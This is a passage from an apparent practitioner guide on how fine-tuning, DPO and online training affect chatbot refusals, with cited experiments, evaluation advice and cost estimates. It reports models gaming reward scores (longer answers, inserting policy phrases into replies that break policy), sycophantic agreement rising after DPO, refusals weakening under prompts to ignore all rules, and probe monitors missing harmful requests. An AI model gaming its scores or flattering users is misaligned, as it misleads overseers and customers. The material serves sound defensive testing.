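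The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, so reckless training did not cause the weaker refusals. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

In a much larger experiment, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, 120 made with LoRA and 18 with full fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning run used 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets and lasted 200 updates. The researchers gave every version the same 288 harmful requests, and two LLM judges labelled the answers. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

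The table covers the LoRA runs, of which each model had 15.

| Model | Harmful compliance before tuning | Runs that rose by 10 points or more | Harmful compliance in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 | 23.3–33.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 | 13.2–35.8% |
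| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 | 13.2–21.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 | 11.1–21.9% |

Full fine-tuning did more damage. All 18 of those versions weakened, and Llama 3.1 8B ended between 53.5 and 84.4 percent.

Training on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) caused nearly all the large rises in the share of harmful requests fulfilled. After training on GSM8K (school mathematics) or MedQA (medical exam questions), most models stayed within a few points of where they started, and Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled at most 1.4 percent of the harmful requests. A plausible reason is that the responses in general instruction datasets answer almost every request directly, and models learn to do the same. Preference pairs for a support bot are closer to general instruction data than to mathematics problems.

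However, training on narrow task data can weaken refusals. Training on GSM8K raised OLMo 2 13B's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, which contradicts Cao and colleagues' result for the same model and dataset.

Chance also affects how much tuning weakens refusals. When Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly three times, changing only the random seed, it complied with 34, 44 and 58 percent of the harmful requests. A good result from one run may not hold for another run of the same script, so a team has to test the exact weights it plans to release. Stopping early gives limited protection. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 percentage points, 9 of them in the first 25 updates.

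### What changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues suggested that training on harmless data might make a model forget its safety training, or that learning to be helpful might compete with learning to refuse. Cao and colleagues tested one form of forgetting, in which the model stops distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the original model's hidden states to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes to the tuned versions without retraining. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that fulfilled 92 percent of the harmful requests.

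The change appeared at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, where the models' representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. In the versions with weaker refusals, the median separation between the two was 38 percent of its original size, against 87 percent in the others. The representations had moved furthest for the harmful requests that a model went on to fulfil.

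A tuned model can thus encode that a request is harmful and still fulfil it. The probes show that this information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers do not claim that the shift at the template causes the weaker refusals. The probes were also less accurate on requests from sources they had not been trained on.

All of these runs used SFT, so they don't show what DPO would do. But they support the earlier warning about reasoning models. After training on the general instruction datasets, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model almost stopped writing out its reasoning before answering.

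### Preference training can weaken refusals too

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods, including SFT, DPO and ORPO, using the same data, LoRA settings and number of training tokens for each. The data covered mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. The rejected answers in the DPO and ORPO pairs included unsafe ones. The researchers then measured how often the models fulfilled harmful requests reworded to get past refusals.

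With up to 50,000 training tokens, the methods gave similar results on Llama 3.1 8B. With more tokens, harmful compliance rose fastest after SFT and DPO, and ORPO kept it lowest when the training data was mathematics. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model fulfilled 8.7 percent of the harmful requests and solved 60.0 percent of the test problems. A variant of SFT that adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts was nearly as safe, fulfilling 9.3 percent of the harmful requests, and solved 73.5 percent of the problems.

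The differences between methods are smaller when averaged over all the training lengths. On mathematics, harmful compliance was 6.8 percent for ORPO, 8.5 for SFT and 9.1 for DPO, with margins of error of 1.0 to 1.3 points. SFT with a penalty for drifting from the original model had the highest average on mathematics, 11.5 percent, although the paper's summary recommends such penalties as protection. On the other three topics, all six methods were between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, which is within the margin of error.

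The DPO formula in *Objective Matters* omits the reference model, so the runs may not have used standard DPO. Also, 800,000 tokens is only about 800 preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each, far less than most DPO runs use. The results are weak evidence for switching to ORPO, but they give a team no reason to assume that DPO alone will preserve refusals.

Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but both models refused less often afterwards. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

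The preference pairs were the cause. The researchers had sampled two answers to each unsafe request from the model itself and preferred refusals to other answers. But the models already refused most of the time, so for over 70 percent of the requests both answers were refusals, and a small reward model chose between them. Training on such similar pairs made the preferred refusals less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement, and some of the lost probability went to answers that fulfilled the request. Training only on pairs in which both answers complied had the same effect.

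A shop could easily build such pairs while working on tone. Suppose the bot twice declines to diagnose a customer's earache, once curtly and once kindly, and a support worker marks the kind refusal as chosen. The label is correct, but many such pairs could teach the bot to start diagnosing. It is safer to pair the kind refusal with a reply that attempts a diagnosis, and to teach the wording of refusals through SFT. If the team keeps the similar pairs, it can add a small SFT term to the DPO loss, which prevented the drop in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

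### Where DPO did no harm

DPO can work well when the pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. When Razin and colleagues trained the same models on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models, refusal rates did not fall.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. SFT on a small, carefully checked dataset taught the model how to phrase refusals, but it also refused 40.5 percent of harmless prompts. DPO on pairs that preferred a refusal to a harmful answer made it better at deciding when to refuse. It then refused 11 percent of harmless prompts and still refused every harmful prompt in the test.

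A small set of high-quality preference pairs can prevent harmful responses about as well as a larger set of ordinary pairs. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fulfilled 24.0 percent of harmful requests worded to discourage refusal after DPO training on 1,000 high-quality safety pairs, and 25.0 percent after training on 5,000 pairs from the full dataset. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,406 filtered pairs also worked better than training it on the larger set they came from.

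*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tests how a second round of DPO affects what a model learned in the first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for harmlessness and helpfulness, a model trained first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness still ranked 95.9 percent of the harmlessness pairs correctly. When the order was reversed, accuracy on the helpfulness pairs fell from 67.3 to 57.4 percent. This suggests that helpfulness training doesn't necessarily erase earlier safety training. But ranking two supplied answers correctly is easier than refusing in a live conversation, so the result doesn't replace a test of the model's own replies.

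*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about ordinary DPO. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues used TRL to tune four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and UltraChat, another set of general conversations, and analysed 235 tuned versions. On the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 points, which could be due to chance. The average change was similar for DPO and SFT, but results varied much less with DPO (a standard deviation of 3.5 points, against 9.9 for SFT).

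These losses are far smaller than those in Cao and colleagues' experiments, possibly because chat models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback and UltraChat, and some of those answers probably decline or qualify risky requests. Taraghi and colleagues also used smaller LoRA matrices and left out 19 versions that had become much worse at conversation.

### LoRA, other adapters and fairness

Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA with three other ways of tuning a small number of parameters. IA3 learns to scale some of the model's internal signals. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the model's weights unchanged and learn extra vectors to add to the prompt. LoRA and IA3 usually preserved safety or slightly improved it, while the two prompt-based methods more often reduced it. P-Tuning lowered safety in all 11 categories of harm.

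The starting model mattered at least as much. Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to 94 percent of the requests before tuning and changed little with tuning. Mistral 7B, which its makers say has no moderation mechanism, started at 55 percent and varied most. Gemma 7B became less safe in every category, although the researchers could not run DPO on it.

Tuning also affected fairness. In one test question, a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say which of them is bad at mathematics, when the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Accuracy on such questions fell by at least 13 points in a quarter of the tuned versions, with the largest losses on questions about nationality and sexual orientation. IA3 did the least damage, followed by LoRA, and DPO was generally less harmful than SFT. Safety scores did not reliably predict these losses,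 so a shop whose bot helps decide whether a customer's claim is honest should test fairness separately.

### Adding safety examples to the training data

The most common remedy is to mix harmful requests and suitable refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. The original model gave answers with the worst score 5.5 percent of the time, and training without safety examples raised that to 31.8 percent. The share was 21.8 percent with 250 safety examples, 19.7 percent with 500 and 22.1 percent with 1,000, so adding more stopped helping while the share was still far above the original.

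The main drawback of restoring refusals is that models also refuse harmless requests. *DataRx* (2026) measures this trade-off on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models tuned on GSM8K and finds that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. A few well-chosen safety examples made models much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but adding more examples sometimes made them more likely to comply again, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

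For DPO, each safety example becomes a pair with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that refusals written by people made a small language model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The model would have been unlikely to write those refusals itself, so training had to change it a lot. The developers then avoided both problems by using a system prompt to have the model write the chosen refusals itself.

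The team also needs harmless requests that look risky, each with a helpful answer marked as preferred over a refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on harmful prompts alone refused 32 to 36 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled disguised harmful ones cut that rate to 14 to 17 percent. The addition also raised compliance with disguised harmful requests, from 2.1 to 5.1 percent when the harmful training prompts were the hardest ones and from 3.1 to 7.9 percent when they were chosen at random.

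For a shop with 2,000 preference pairs, a reasonable first attempt would be 100 safety pairs and 100 pairs with harmless lookalikes. The lookalikes should be questions from the shop's own business, such as the earlier one about safe listening volume.

Another approach is to remove the ordinary examples that weaken refusals most. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it moves the model's hidden states in the direction associated with compliance. Models tuned on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than the originals. The method requires access to the hidden states, which an open-weight model provides. It may also remove examples the bot needs.

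### The system prompt and the learning rate

A safety instruction in the system prompt, such as one telling the bot to decline harmful requests, is the easiest protection to add. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends leaving this instruction out during training and adding it when the model goes into use. The tuned models lost the most safety on inputs in the same format as their training data.

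This can be combined with the earlier advice to train on the exact text that the live bot will receive, though the two seem to conflict. Only the general safety instruction needs to differ between training and use. The turn markers, the shop's own instructions and the retrieved policies should stay the same, because the bot depends on them to do its job. Any mismatch can also make ordinary answers worse, so the team should test the finished bot with and without the safety instruction.

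The evidence on learning rates is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally worsened the damage to safety. Taraghi and colleagues compared rates of 0.00002 and 0.001 and found no consistent effect on safety, though the lower rate helped fairness. When two settings give equally good replies to customers, it makes sense to choose the one with the lower rate. But a rate low enough to leave refusals unchanged may also be too low to change the bot's tone.

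### Filter models

A filter model is a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 2, which Taraghi and colleagues used to judge answers, is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained for this purpose, and it also labels the category of harm. WildGuard and ShieldGemma are similar filters. In a live chatbot, the filter can check the customer's message before the bot answers and the bot's reply before the customer sees it. Tuning the chatbot doesn't weaken the filter, because the two have separate weights.

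A filter needs its own GPU memory and delays every message. It also makes mistakes. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones. The shop should therefore reply cautiously to a flagged message or transfer the customer to staff, rather than block the customer.

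Cao and colleagues suggest monitoring with a probe at the end of the request, which needs almost no extra computation and keeps working after the model has been tuned. But with its original threshold, the probe caught only 27 to 51 percent of harmful requests from sources it had not been trained on, so it would be a weak filter on its own.

A general filter would also miss a false refund promise, which contains nothing dangerous.

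### A test before and after training

Before release, a team should test the original and the tuned model on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound risky. Public test sets cover both kinds of request. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts that a cautious model might wrongly refuse and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. The team should add requests from its own business, in each of its customers' languages.

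Both models should answer with the live bot's system prompt and at a temperature of zero. The filter should be off, because it would hide changes in the model. Cao and colleagues' judges sorted answers into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. Without the last category, a model that produces nonsense may appear safe. If the team plans to use Llama Guard as its filter, it should choose a different judge, or the test will repeat the filter's mistakes.

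Some results are clear without a statistical test. The original Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 2 of Cao and colleagues' 288 harmful requests, one version tuned on Alpaca fulfilled 170, and one tuned on GSM8K fulfilled 1. Smaller changes are harder to judge. In the following invented example, the shop decides in advance to accept a rise of at most 2 percentage points in compliance with harmful requests and at most 3 points in needless refusals.

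| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, of 288 | Harmless requests refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 (0.7%) | 15 (6.0%) |
| DPO on the shop's pairs | 14 (4.9%) | 11 (4.4%) |
| Same, plus safety pairs | 3 (1.0%) | 41 (16.4%) |
| Same, plus harmless lookalikes | 5 (1.7%) | 19 (7.6%) |

The first DPO run fails because harmful compliance rose by 4.2 points. Suppose the tuned model fulfilled 13 harmful requests that the original had refused, and refused one that the original had fulfilled. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time.

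Adding safety pairs fixes that problem, but the bot then refuses one harmless request in six. This version would look almost as safe as the original on a test of harmful compliance alone, which would not show how many customers it turned away. The fourth model, trained with the harmless lookalikes as well, stays within both limits.

Like the quality tests, the final check needs a fresh set of requests. Staff should also read every answer the judge labelled as compliance, because one detailed set of instructions for fraud can matter more than four vague replies. The totals can also hide a weak category. With 30 requests in a category, as in Qi and colleagues' test, one extra failure moves that category's score by more than 3 percentage points, so the team should add requests in the categories that matter most to its business. Neither set of requests would detect flattery learned from user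 ratings, which needs its own test.

Even with only 5 failures in 288 requests, the true rate of harmful compliance on similar requests could be as high as 4 percent.

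## What a custom alignment pipeline adds

A single DPO run trains a model on preference pairs collected beforehand. Specialist teams also collect new answers from the model as it improves, score them automatically, and train in several stages with tests in between. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of two such pipelines, Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, so outsiders can see what each stage contributed.

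### How the Allen Institute built Tulu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started with a list of skills: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, following instructions, chat and safety. They chose tests of each skill to guide their decisions. For every skill except safety, they also set aside tests whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. They then gathered training prompts for each skill and removed any that overlapped with the tests.

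A shop could write one page of rules for its bot. The rules might require the bot to solve the customer's problem in under 80 words, promise nothing outside the returns policy and pass legal threats to staff, and each rule could have its own set of test questions.

The Tulu 3 team ran SFT on about 939,000 prompts, 12 percent of which concerned safety or other requests that the model should not simply fulfil. It then ran DPO on a mixture that included about 19,000 pairs in which one answer came from the SFT checkpoint. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 tasks that a program could check. Half were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with a testable condition, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one earned none, and PPO trained the model to earn more points.

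The table shows the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 scores | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

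The average score rose 4.5 points after SFT, and DPO accounted for 4.1 of them. Reinforcement learning helped mainly with the skills it targeted, mathematics and instruction following, and at 70 billion parameters it left the average unchanged at 76.2. A team that cares mostly about chat would therefore have got nearly all the benefit by stopping after DPO.

Safety scores fell at both stages, even though the preference data included some safety prompts. The largest drop was on harmful requests that came with instructions to ignore all rules, which the model handled safely 88.3 percent of the time after SFT and 62.0 percent at the end. A team that adds stages has to repeat its refusal tests after each one.

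Some gains were smaller on the tests held back until the end. The model's score on MATH, which the team had used during development, rose by 12 points between SFT and the final model, but its score on a held-back mathematics test rose by only 3. Lambert and colleagues put the difference down partly to the model having learned to write its working in a typesetting code that the second test did not require.

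### What Olmo 3 changed

For Olmo 3, the institute trained three kinds of model from the same base: one that reasons at length, one that answers directly, and one for research that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The direct model had its own training data for calling outside software and for multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* also describes extending reinforcement learning from mathematics and precise instructions to programming and to general chat, where no program can check whether an answer is good. Better engineering made the reinforcement learning stage four times faster.

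Later training stages may not remove a fault that an earlier one introduced. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users in a flattering way. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs that a GPT model had judged produced less flattery than training only on those that paired a large model's answer with a small model's. The institute did not intend either kind of pair to teach agreement, so only a test for it would have exposed the problem.

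Because the institute released everything, other groups can rerun individual stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model was trained on, repeated Olmo 3's DPO stage at 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. It also trained the institute's DPO checkpoint with GRPO for 450 steps.

### From offline to online training

Ordinary DPO is called offline because it trains on a fixed set of answers. The alternatives below let the model write new answers, and they differ in how often it does so and what it learns from them.

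Suppose the shop's bot writes four replies to the broken-headphones complaint, and a reward model scores them 2, 5, 6 and 7.

Rejection sampling keeps the reply that scored 7 and discards the rest. The team does this for thousands of prompts, runs SFT on the replies it kept, and can then repeat the process with the improved model. Some teams also use the lower-scoring replies to build preference pairs.

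Online DPO pairs the best reply with the worst, here 7 with 2, and applies the usual DPO loss. The updated model then answers the next batch of prompts, so every pair consists of replies from the current model.

Semi-online DPO does the same, except that a separate copy of the model generates the answers, and the software refreshes that copy only once every *s* updates. Training is fully online if *s* is 1 and offline if the software never refreshes the copy. With a larger *s*, many GPUs can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

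GRPO learns from all four replies. It compares each reply's score with the average of its group:

advantage = score − average score of the group

The average here is 5, so the advantages are −3, 0, 1 and 2. The update makes the tokens of the last two replies more likely and those of the first less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The second reply has no effect. Some versions also divide the advantages by the spread of the scores. The group average replaces PPO's value model, but GRPO usually keeps PPO's drift penalty.

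If all four replies get the same score, neither GRPO nor online DPO learns anything from that prompt. This often happens when a program marks answers as right or wrong and the question is very easy or very hard.

### The case that offline DPO has a ceiling

The strongest evidence for online training comes from *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on chat, where a public reward model, Athene, scored them. For the offline runs, the same Llama model wrote the answers before training began, and the same program or reward model scored them, so the comparison isolates the effect of refreshing the answers during training.

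| Training | Math500 (accuracy) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On all three tests, offline DPO achieved about half the improvement of online DPO. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, which suggests that fresh answers matter more than the choice of loss. Refreshing the copy of the model that generates answers only every 100 updates gave 58.9 percent in mathematics, as good as any other setting, but made training unstable in chat.

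The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through them about 47 times. Most offline datasets are far larger, and offline DPO might have come closer with more prompts. The researchers also tried only one starting model.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, starting from the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tulu 2. For each dataset, they trained one model directly with DPO and used the same pairs to train a reward model for PPO. PPO scored higher on all five, but by an average of only 0.7 points across six groups of tests. It did better at programming (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (2.5).

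### The case for better data first

In the same experiments, the choice of dataset made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues used DPO on 14 preference datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Switching from DPO to PPO on a given dataset added 0.1 to 1.2 points. DPO scored 61.0 on the best dataset, UltraFeedback with its separate ratings averaged, while PPO scored at most 58.7 on the other four datasets it was tested on.

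Part of that range comes from one bad source, the votes from the Chatbot Arena website. They lowered the safety score from 91.8 to as little as 58.1, apparently because the site's volunteers often preferred the more toxic answer. Without those votes, the choice of dataset still made a difference of up to 4.8 points.

The Tulu 3 team found that PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower when both used the same prompts, although the team had not tuned the reward model and thought that more work might have improved the result. They also tried online DPO on mathematics problems, starting from a model already trained with DPO. After 200,000 sampled answers, GSM8K scores had barely changed and MATH scores had fallen. Rejection sampling brought too little improvement to justify its computation.

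In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared alignment methods on more than average quality. They took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had been through SFT without safety data and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO on about 20,000 general and safety pairs. They also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one. A larger Llama model judged the answers, including those to types of prompt not used in training.

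On one unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the SFT model gave harmful answers 91 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent for best-of-16, 46 for ORPO, 34 for KTO, and about 2 for both DPO and PPO. On another set, it was 11 percent for DPO and 18 for PPO. DPO and KTO stayed most accurate on unfamiliar prompts, but DPO wrote the longest answers. PPO came closest to being both brief and constructive when it refused. All the methods except ORPO made answers to the same prompt more alike in meaning than they were after SFT.

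LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023, and current chat models start with far more safety training, so these percentages will not carry over to them. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that offline training inherently generalizes poorly.

The two groups measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement. Lanchantin and colleagues reported large gains on chat tests judged by a language model, while Ivison and colleagues averaged over many tests that chat training hardly affects. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points, still far less than the 30 points that separated online from offline DPO at Meta. A stronger reward model does not explain the remaining gap, because replacing Ivison's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

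Offline DPO seems to stop improving a model when a team keeps training on the same answers. In these results, getting past that limit didn't require reinforcement learning, since DPO on fresh answers did as well as GRPO. For a support bot, I expect the first few points of improvement to come from better preference pairs and the next few from newer ones.

### When the model games its score

Online training brings back RLHF's problem of answers that score higher than they deserve. Athene, like many reward models, gave long answers higher scores, and answers grew longer during training in the chat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues. To compensate, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted score.

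In mathematics, by contrast, answers sometimes became very short and less accurate when the researchers left the reference model unchanged throughout an online run. Updating the reference model along with the copy that wrote the answers reduced this risk.

Improvement on one test can also hide declines on others. As Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores for mathematics and following precise instructions fell. Lanchantin and colleagues' model fell from 47.4 to 35.0 percent on Math500 after online training on chat alone. When they mixed chat and mathematics tasks in one run, the model reached 57.3 percent on Math500 and still doubled its win rate on AlpacaEval.

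A shop might replace the reward model with an LLM judge that grades replies against a rubric, with points for solving the problem, following the policy and staying brief. A bot trained this way could learn to write "in line with our returns policy" in every reply, including those that break the policy. Where possible, a program should check the facts. It can compare the purchase date in the order record with the 30-day limit and give no points to a reply that promises a refund on an older purchase. Lambert and colleagues found that training on the program's score alone worked better for mathematics than adding a reward model's score.

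The shop also needs a judge that isn't used in training. If the training score rises but the judge's ratings do not, the bot is probably exploiting flaws in the scoring. Staff can confirm this quickly by reading the 50 highest-scoring replies, where the exploits will appear.

### What a pipeline costs

The final runs for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model were fairly cheap. The last column assumes $3 per GPU-hour.

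| Run | GPUs and hours | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8 for 10 hours | 80 | $240 |
| Reward model | 8 for 9 hours | 72 | $216 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 for 65 hours | 520 | $1,560 |

Most of the expense comes from experiments before the final runs. In the Tulu 3 comparison of algorithms, one PPO run took about 448 GPU-hours and one DPO run took 32, so a team could try 14 DPO settings in the GPU time of one PPO run. Results also varied by chance. When Tulu 3 repeated SFT at 70 billion parameters with three random seeds, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a larger spread than many of the improvements it was looking for.

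Larger models cost far more. Post-training the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about nine days, including a four-way search for the SFT learning rate on 1,024 GPUs. The institute later continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes, that extension alone cost about $226,000. Cluster faults stretched the DPO stage over several days and delayed the reinforcement-learning stage by at least a day.

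Online training also needs more GPUs at once, because some generate answers while others train the model. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 H200 GPUs to train a model that a team can tune on one with LoRA.

Staff are harder to get than computing power, which can be rented. *Tülu 3* lists nine people who built the models and their training data, and about a dozen who worked on evaluation and on keeping test questions out of the training data. A company with one machine-learning engineer could run the published code but would struggle to notice when a reward model had gone wrong.

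### Cheaper steps before a full pipeline

A second round of DPO needs the fewest resources. The team samples new answers from the tuned bot, labels them and trains again. For 2,000 pairs, this takes about 33 hours of staff time and less than one GPU-hour. It makes sense if reviewers still find one of the bot's answers clearly better than another, and if the first set of pairs didn't cover the faults they note.

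The new round should use new prompts. Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts, and the average result did not improve. Each new round starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed, so the team should keep comparing the bot with the original model on both refusals and quality.

Best-of-n filtering, the next step up, helps when the bot can write a good reply but seldom does. If one reply in five is good, the chance of getting at least one good reply is 36 percent with two samples and 83 percent with eight. An LLM judge can shortlist the best and worst of the eight for staff to check. The judge has to be strong but need not be proprietary. In a test by Lambert and colleagues, a model trained on pairs labelled by Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2, against 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels and 56.6 with those of the 70-billion-parameter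 Llama. Filtering can't help if the model never writes a good reply, which is why best-of-16 did so little for safety in the experiment by Janiak and colleagues.

A public reward model is worth trying when labelling has become the bottleneck. It can score thousands of replies an hour, which makes semi-online DPO practical. Its leaderboard rank is a poor guide to how well it will train a chatbot. Ivison and colleagues raised a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 61.0 to 79.8 by training it on more data, but the chat model they trained with it got slightly worse. A better test is to have the reward model pick the best of 16 replies to each of 200 customer questions, then ask staff to compare its picks with ordinary replies. If they don't prefer the picks, training the bot to raise its reward score is unlikely to please customers. The reward model also wasn't trained on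 the shop's policy, so a program or a person still has to check the bot's promises.

Hosted online training is the last option to try. A service such as Tinker supplies the GPUs, but the team still has to write the scoring code and watch for the model gaming it. Two signs justify the expense. One is that several rounds of DPO on fresh answers have each brought a measurable improvement, and alternating between sampling and training by hand is now the bottleneck. The other is that a program can check an important part of the job, such as whether the bot filled in a refund request correctly. If the last round of DPO changed nothing, the team should look for a better scorer or better prompts before paying for more frequent updates.
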